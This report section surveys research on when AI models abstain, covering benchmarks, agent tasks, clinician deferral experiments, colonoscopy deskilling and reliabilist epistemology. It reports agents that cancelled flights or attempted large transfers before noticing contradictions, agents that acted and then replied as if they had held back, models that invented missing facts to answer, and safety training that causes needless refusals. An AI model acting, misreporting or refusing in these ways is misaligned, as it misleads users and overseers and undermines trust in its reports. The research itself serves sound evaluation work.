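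### The effect of reasoning training

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train it to do this mainly on maths, science and programming problems, where a program can often check the result. One might expect such a model to be better at identifying problems that can't be solved.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on maths and science questions. They solved more of the answerable problems, but when a problem was unanswerable, they often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

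Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed the same on one data set and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which models lose the ability to abstain. The developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, published a copy after each stage. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned to imitate good replies and then to prefer better replies to worse ones. It got worse after the last stage, in which the model earned a reward whenever a program verified its answer. Abstention on questions with missing details, however, fell sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained too few such questions.

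The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, all of them small by current standards. The results for Tülu 3 are consistent with it, but they don't show that every kind of reasoning training has this effect. A developer could include unsolvable problems during training and reward the model for pointing them out. The scores in *AbstentionBench* also describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now old.

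### Why guessing pays

A more general explanation is that many tests reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain, an argument that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites from Kalai and colleagues (2025). On a test that counts only right answers, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that always answers.

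For example, suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others.

| | Declines the other 40 | Guesses all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score if only right answers count | 60 | 70 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | 60 | 40 |

This is Chow's rule expressed in points. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, answering is always the better choice. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 80% with a penalty of four.

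The argument explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but it doesn't establish whether a model could do otherwise. A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate p fairly well. The argument also fits guesses at obscure dates, which are sometimes right, better than guesses at the dog's weight, which gain nothing on a test that includes unanswerable questions. Models more likely guess the dog's weight because most tests contain only answerable questions, so looking for an answer is always the right policy.

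### When the model lacks the knowledge

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test called *AA-Omniscience* that penalises guesses. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Every question has an answer, and the models being tested have to recall it without looking anything up.

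The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining costs nothing. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined).

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, answering 57% of all the questions correctly, but its net score was only 20. The rest follows from these two numbers:

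- Wrong answers: 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions.
- Declined or partly answered: 100 − 57 − 37 = 6%.
- Hallucination rate: 37 / (37 + 6) = 86%.

When GPT-5.5 did not have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining. If partial answers count as declined, it answered 94% of the questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score at the time, 33. It was right on at most 56% of the questions, so it was wrong on at most about 23%.

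In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table gives three models in full. Some of the figures come from the same arithmetic, and the row for Carbon doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.

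| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (old questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (new questions) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (new questions) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on most of the questions it could not answer correctly. Carbon was less accurate but declined most of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

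Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If only right answers count, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. If each wrong answer loses one point, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. If each loses four points, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 would score −20, below the zero that a model would get by never answering. Fable 5.1 might therefore suit someone who wants ideas to check, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't check the answers.

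A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new questions, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three. It therefore can't have been right on much more than 48% of the questions, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half or more. On the old questions, in September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

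Artificial Analysis has also changed how this test counts in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy now makes up 10% of the overall score, and the share of misses that are not wrong answers makes up 5%. In the 100-question example, a model that declined the 40 it didn't know would earn 11 of these 15 points, and one that guessed would earn 7. This gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to train their models to decline. However, a model that declined every question would earn 5 points, as many as one that answered them all and got half right.

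Many chatbots can search the web, but this should help with missing knowledge only if the model uses the right search terms. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expanded the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" would search for the wrong thing.

### Agents that should stop

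An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send emails, delete files or transfer money. If an agent acts when it should have stopped, the damage may be impossible to undo. It may also be unable to tell that it should stop until it has looked something up and found the problem.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 263 pairs of tasks that run in simulated settings. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a slide file on privacy law is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should abstain, the file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025.

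An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act would score at most 25%. To pass the version in which it should abstain, the agent must not take the action and must either say that it is refusing or ask a question. A program checked the actions, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness, though it affects the scoring of replies more than the scoring of actions.

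Across 17 models, agents were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). GPT-4o, one of the two best models in *AbstentionBench*, came last with 33.0%.

The two leaders got there in different ways.

| | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Pairs passed |
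|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

If a model completed the normal version of a task, it was slightly less likely to abstain correctly in the version where it should abstain (average correlation −0.10). Models were also no more likely to abstain correctly when the requested action would change something, such as sending an email (58.5%), than when the request was for a report (61.8%).

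Agents recognised some reasons to stop much more reliably than others. They passed 67% of the pairs in which they lacked a suitable tool, but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence, such as the two dates for the slide file. An agent can hardly overlook a missing tool, because the task is impossible without it, but it can ignore conflicting evidence by picking one source and finishing the task.

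### How agents go wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted the tasks in which the agent should have abstained by what it did and what it told the user.

| What the agent did | Share |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Held back but didn't refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Carried on and raised no objection | 19.7% |
| Acted, then replied as if it had held back | 2.6% |

The first figure differs slightly from the 59.1% above, which is an average over eight types of task. The behavior in the second row does no direct harm, but the user may think the job is done. The behavior in the last row is rare and the most dangerous, because the user is falsely reassured about an action that may be irreversible. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the tasks that involved such actions.

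Often the agent did things in the wrong order. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before detecting the contradiction. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

The researchers ran each task only once per model, so the result for any one task could be luck. The tasks seem sound, since three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

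### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Some models express uncertainty in their reasoning and then answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they let their judge read the chain of reasoning as well as the final answer. For instance, a model might write that a figure was missing and still give a definite result.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reading the reasoning also led the judge to count more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. This was especially true for s1.1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and check its own work. A model that expresses doubt about every question will also express doubt about the ones it can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues add that the written reasoning may not show how a model arrives at its answer.

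Slobodkin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the numbers inside overconfident language models carry information about whether a question is answerable, even when the model goes on to answer an unanswerable one. If this is also true of newer models, developers could build a separate check that uses these numbers, much like the detectors that use a classifier's features.

The behaviour of agents supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues looked at failures in which the reason to stop came up only during the task. In 74% of them, the agent had already received the decisive information from a tool and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label that read "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. It is hard to tell whether the agent in such cases failed to see what the information implied or gave more weight to finishing the task, and the two problems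 would need different remedies.

### Remedies and needless refusals

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes the situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but anyone who sets up a chatbot can add such an instruction in minutes and test it on their own questions.

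Developers can add unanswerable questions to a model's training data, particularly questions with missing details, which Kirichenko and colleagues suspect are rare in current data. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that extra training can improve how well a model states its uncertainty.

Training can also make a model refuse too much. Liu and colleagues point to two sets of test questions, OR-Bench and XSTest, which show that safety training leads models to refuse harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because of the word. The model could answer these requests, but training on unanswerable questions carries a similar risk. A model that sees many of them may learn to hedge whenever a question looks difficult. Training on pairs of near-identical examples, one answerable and one not, should reduce this, because the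 model can't do well on both by always hedging.

How much needless refusal is acceptable depends on how often the agent should hold back. In Liu and colleagues' test, it should have held back on half of the tasks, a far larger share than in most jobs. Suppose it should hold back on only 100 of 2,000 requests and the success rates stay the same.

| | Fails to abstain properly (of 100) | Fails to act (of 1,900) |
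|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 | 446 |

Opus 4.7 would avoid 14 failures to abstain but leave 266 more tasks undone. That is worthwhile only if a failure to abstain is about 20 times as bad as leaving a task undone. It might be for bank transfers, but probably not for sorting emails. An agent can also leave a task undone because it gets stuck rather than because it refuses needlessly, so the table somewhat overstates the downside of caution.

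The size of the penalty for wrong answers, in a test or in training, lets the developer set how sure the model should be before it answers. But one penalty can't suit every use of a general-purpose model. A penalty that suits questions about drug doses would make the model decline too many questions in a pub quiz. The developer could instead state in each prompt how serious a mistake would be, although a model that misjudges how likely it is to be right would still answer too often or too rarely.

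For agents, some of the checking can happen outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) for a checkpoint before each action, a gate in the sense used earlier. It blocks the action if the instructions are incomplete, if nobody has verified a necessary fact or if the agent lacks the authority. The agent then has to ask the user, check the fact or hand the task over. A simple version could require a confirmed seat on a new flight before the agent cancels the old booking, which would have stopped the seven models regardless of what they had noticed.

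### Are newer models better?

On factual questions, newer models have clearly improved. The best net scores on the original 6,000 questions rose quickly:

- When the test came out in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.
- Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.
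- In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 33.
- In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it declines more often. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of the old questions, wrong on 24%, and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. That is ten points more right answers than GPT-5.5 gave in April, but only three points more declined or partial ones, so most of the difference comes from knowledge. By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered more than a third of the new questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed part of the improvement between two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to fewer hallucinations.

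Models probably didn't get their high scores by memorising the test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average net score was almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones. But none of the questions has a false premise or leaves out a detail needed to answer it. A model that declines when it can't recall a date may still calculate a dose for a dog when the user hasn't given the dog's weight.

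The evidence for agents is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that the ability to abstain rose by 22 percentage points from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 13 points among the Claude models. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro is larger than Gemini 3 Flash, and the Claude models also differ in size, so the gains may come from size as much as from progress. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the share of pairs passed fell from 49.6% for GPT-5 to 40.6% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 52.5% for GPT-5.5. Later models in the series tended to act more successfully but abstain less well.

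The 17 models do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Gemini 4 models. Liu and colleagues have published their tasks and the program that generates new ones, so developers can test these models on tasks that could not have been in their training data.

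## Do people judge better when a model says it does not apply?

When a gate blocks a model's output or the model abstains, a person has to notice the message, set aside anything the model has already suggested, and decide the case alone. Developers often assume that people will do this as well as they would have without the model. Experiments show that this is only partly true, and that how well people decide depends on what they see on the screen.

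The cases a model refers to people are often harder than average. If it refers the cases it is least confident about, most will be blurred, borderline or unusual, and people may find them difficult for the same reasons. This is less of a problem when cases are referred because they don't meet the model's application conditions. For example, an eye specialist may have no trouble reading a retinal photograph from a camera the model wasn't designed for.

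### Telling people that a model has deferred

A model "defers" when it passes a case to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what that person should see. The task was to decide whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti showed an animal. About seven in ten such photographs are empty, because wind or heat can set off the camera, and the animals in the others may be far away or half hidden.

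The model gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1. A program deferred to a person when the score fell in a middle range where people were more likely than the model to be right. This happened for about 1% of photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest. The researchers estimated that people would need at most 3 hours a month to check the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours to check every photograph.

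They then recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Each person saw 20 with each of four combinations of messages. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two figures in the last column were calculated from averages in the paper.

| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
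| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | About 57% |

When the model's prediction was hidden, telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and look more carefully. They didn't measure how long people looked, so they couldn't check this.

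Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy, although the model was right as often as it was wrong. Among people who were not told about the deferral, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Most people already answered correctly on the photographs the model got right, so a right prediction had fewer answers to correct. If these effects hold in general, showing predictions helps only when the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases, because the gains and losses roughly balance at that rate (5.1 × 0.63 ≈ 8.7 × 0.37). The model's actual figure was 57.7%, just below that.

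Even without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. So deferral sent people the photographs on which the model did poorly, but they could offer little help with them.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern for every task or level of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test. The deferral message helped both, but the other messages had somewhat different effects.

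### Deferring to doctors

Developers usually use simulation to estimate the benefit of a program that decides when to rely on a model and when to defer to a doctor. They take stored cases with decisions from both, use whichever decision the program would have chosen, and count the errors. One such program is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. Compared with the usual process in British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing a larger share of cancers, though Google DeepMind described the medical setting as hypothetical.

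These calculations assume that doctors decide a deferred case just as they would without a model. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right, and doctors working alone got 62% of the other 100 right. The simulated total is 917 correct decisions. If the doctors' accuracy falls to 55% when they know the model has deferred, the actual total is 910.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease (COPD). Each cause has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three, so the clinicians made three decisions for each patient.

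The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, about half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that would probably have misled them. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 10% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers the decisions for which the model's prediction was misleading.

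| | Clinician alone | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding misleading predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. For patients with respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be worse than an unneeded one.

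Clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring everyone to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral gives no information about the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the withheld ones. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure may stop looking for other causes. This couldn't happen in the Serengeti experiment, because each photograph had only one prediction.

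The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Tiredness doesn't easily explain why missed treatments rose while unneeded treatments stayed about the same.

### Wrong advice to experts and novices

Training gives a little protection against wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, misleading predictions lowered physicians' accuracy from 62% to 52%. The drop was larger, from 66% to 48%, for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. This group also gained more when the model deferred, recovering to 61%, while physicians recovered to 54%. The experiment had too few participants to test these differences properly.

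People also rely on a model more when they are unsure. In the Serengeti experiment, showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points among less confident answers and 4.5 points among more confident ones. So if a gate fails to withhold the model's output on a difficult case, the people who see it are especially likely to follow it.

People who distrust AI advice can still be misled by it. Bondi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Wrong advice still made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. But professionals don't always follow a model. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff who screened calls about child maltreatment recognised many of a risk tool's mistakes.

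### Warnings that leave the answer on the screen

Unlike a system that withholds the model's answer, a disclaimer lets the user still read it. The closest comparison in these experiments is the Serengeti condition in which people saw both the model's prediction and a message that it had deferred. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 41.9% of the time if they saw only its prediction, compared with an average of 50.6% across the other three conditions, including the one with both messages. A short warning seems to have undone most of the harm from a wrong prediction, but overall accuracy was still about three percentage points higher when people saw the warning without the prediction.

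A chatbot's disclaimer will probably improve people's judgment less than the deferral message in the experiment. Participants saw that message on only half of the photographs, so it seemed specific to the photograph in front of them. When a disclaimer appears under every answer, users can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. Chatbots also give reasons, and a fluent paragraph about chest pain may be harder to disregard than the words "no animal present".

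A 2021 review by Bhatt and colleagues, cited by Bondi and colleagues, found that people may misread uncertainty stated as a number, although such numbers can also improve their decisions. Someone who has not studied statistics may find a plain category such as "deferred" easier to understand.

Neither experiment tested advice given outside the conditions the model was designed for. The Serengeti photographs all came from one collection, and the program deferred because the model's scores were in the middle range. Jabbour and colleagues used the kind of patients their model was built for, and withheld predictions because they were wrong.

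A gate that checks conditions could work better than these deferrals because it can show why it withheld a prediction. A doctor who reads "not tested in pregnancy" has no reason to think the model found the patient healthy. But a gate could also work worse, because real gates miss many unfamiliar inputs, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' mechanism withheld every prediction it was supposed to. Users who get used to warnings may start to treat an output without one as approved.

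### Colonoscopy with the program switched off

Setting the model aside helps only if the person can still do the task without it. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Some hospitals use programs that mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

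*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations from the three months before the program's introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

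| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without the program | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without the program | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the program | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without the program fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to depend on the program and had become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when a program marked growths.

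The study was not randomised, though, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), argued that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment doesn't account for doctors' fatigue.

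The last row of the table also complicates the explanation, because the rate with the program was only 25.3%. If the program helped and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, that rate should have been above 28.4%. Either the program couldn't make up for less careful searching, or something else lowered both rates.

The rate also fell more for the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than for the 14 male doctors, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% could be due to chance. An unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

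In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When a program reliably finds growths, doctors practise finding them less and may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. On this view, the change becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the program is unavailable or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

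### Later evidence on colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about skill loss only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. Two other studies found no loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without an AI program, then with one, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

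| | Before | With the program | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the program than before getting it. But the study can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is uncertain too. The study also had no comparison group that never used the program.

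*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers 4,712 patients over three years at a single hospital, which had the detection program in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over time, and doctors who had high detection rates before the hospital installed the program kept them.

Even a loss as large as the Polish one could be worth accepting if the program were nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such programs raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose doctors start at 28.4% and fall to 22.4% without the program. The overall benefit then depends on what the 8.1 points are added to:

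- If the program adds them to the original rate, detection with it is 36.5%. Overall detection improves if the program is available for more than about 43% of patients.
- If the program adds them to the reduced rate, detection with it is only 30.5%, and the program has to be available for more than about 74% of patients.

If a gate rejected one patient in ten, overall detection would improve in both cases, but the rejected patients would be examined less carefully than they would have been before the hospital bought the program.

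### Losing a chatbot in the middle of a task

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on the use of language models, with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and some had a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

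In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for a control group that never had it. Part of this gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a check that people with the chatbot could pass without knowing any maths. The second experiment instead screened participants with a test before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. People in the chatbot group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), though this difference could be due to chance.

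People in the second experiment had used the chatbot in different ways.

| | Number of people | Solved without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% |
| Said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored it did much better than the control group, which suggests that they were better at fractions or more motivated, although scores on the initial test did not differ significantly. If the chatbot had no effect on the 119 people who ignored it or asked for hints, the other 189 would have needed to solve about 75% without it for the whole group to match the control group. They solved 65% with it, so most of the gap would be an effect of the chatbot.

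The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. It shows that people may do worse immediately after losing help, but not that they have permanently lost a skill. A closed gate puts people in a similar position, because they have to continue alone after a series of cases in which they could get the answer by asking.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies for which these experiments give a number.

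| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the model deferred, prediction hidden (Bondi and colleagues) | 58.4% right | 61.9% right |
| Hide the prediction as well as saying that the model deferred (Bondi and colleagues) | About 59% right | 61.9% right |
| Replace misleading predictions with a message (Jabbour and colleagues) | 50% right | 55% right |
| Use hints instead of answers (Liu and colleagues) | 65% solved | 76% solved |

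The last difference is the largest but also the least certain, because participants chose whether to ask for hints. A 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited in the fractions paper, provides better evidence for the same idea. High-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced this harm but did not remove it.

Hiding the output is the best supported of these remedies, at least when the model is wrong about as often as it is right. It works only if the system hides the output before anyone has read it. Hospitals that use it also need to watch for missed treatments. A separate prompt for each condition whose output is hidden, such as "decide whether to treat for pneumonia", might help, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test one.

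Another option is to ask for the person's own view before showing the model's prediction. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept advice. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Bondi and colleagues cite, found that such methods can reduce over-reliance. Reading the case first is not enough. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians read each patient's details before seeing any prediction but didn't have to commit to a diagnosis, and misleading predictions still lowered their accuracy.

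Training people on the model's known failures might also help. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues cite Kunar and Watson (2023), who found that drawing people's attention to a detection aid's fallibility helped them find cancers. The Serengeti participants all practised on ten examples, including one that the model got wrong, so the experiment can't show how much this training helped.

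Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the program switched off, to preserve unaided skill. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without it separately. Nobody has yet shown how much practice would be enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they regularly worked without the program. If the fall was a real loss of skill, ordinary days without the program did not prevent it.

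### Simple and stable limits

People may use a model's limits well if the limits are simple and rarely change. A doctor can remember that a system is only for adults with diabetes and plan ahead for the patients it excludes. A confidence threshold is harder to learn because two patients who look alike to the doctor may fall on different sides of it, and the side a patient falls on can change whenever the developer updates the model.

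Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn to deal with deferral. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% when the model deferred, and overall accuracy returned to its starting level of 61%. Among the other 181, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. The experienced users were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Their profession alone can't explain the difference, because missed treatments also rose among physicians as a group, from 32% to 43%. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiment did not compare simple limits with complicated ones.

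A simple limit works only if people want to follow it. Tesla's restriction of Autosteer to limited-access highways was simple and stable, but many drivers ignored it. A doctor whose patient is outside a system's age range has less reason to ignore the limit if someone else is available to read the image.

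## Can an output justify belief when its conditions fail or go unchecked?

A doctor who acts on a model's output usually believes it, often without anyone having checked whether the patient meets the model's conditions. Philosophical discussion of such beliefs mostly starts from reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly leads to true beliefs. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, explains that the theory suits learned models because someone who believes whatever a model outputs has a chance of being right equal to the model's accuracy over the relevant situations.

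Reliabilism doesn't require the user to know that the process is reliable. A nurse who has never read a retinal system's conditions of use can still be justified in believing its output, provided the system is reliable for patients like hers. If her camera is the wrong type and the system often errs on that camera's pictures, her belief is unjustified, even if she couldn't have known.

Goldman added that a belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led them to give it up. Suppose the manual lists the permitted cameras and the nurse could have read the name on hers. Skipping that check leaves her belief unjustified if the check would have ruled the picture out, but makes no difference if the picture would have passed.

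Evidentialists, such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence the person has. On their view, a user who has good evidence that a model's conditions hold can be justified in believing its output even when those conditions fail. Without such evidence, the user may be unjustified even if the conditions hold.

### One output, several error rates

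A single output is either right or wrong, so only a kind of process can have a degree of reliability. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman objected that the process behind any belief belongs to many kinds at once. Someone who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree has used eyesight, eyesight in daylight, and a method of identifying trees by their leaves. These kinds differ in reliability, and reliabilism doesn't specify which one determines whether the belief is justified.

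The same happens with a model. Suppose it reports disease in an image from a particular scanner at a particular hospital. The figures below are made up.

| The output counted as one of | Positive results | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The country's | 100,000 | 90,000 (90%) |
| The scanner type's | 8,000 | 6,240 (78%) |
| The hospital's | 500 | 470 (94%) |
| The hospital's from that scanner type | 40 | 24 (60%) |

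All four counts are accurate. If justification requires a process that is right at least 85% of the time, the doctor's belief is justified when we group the output with others from the hospital or the country, but not when we group it with others from the same type of scanner.

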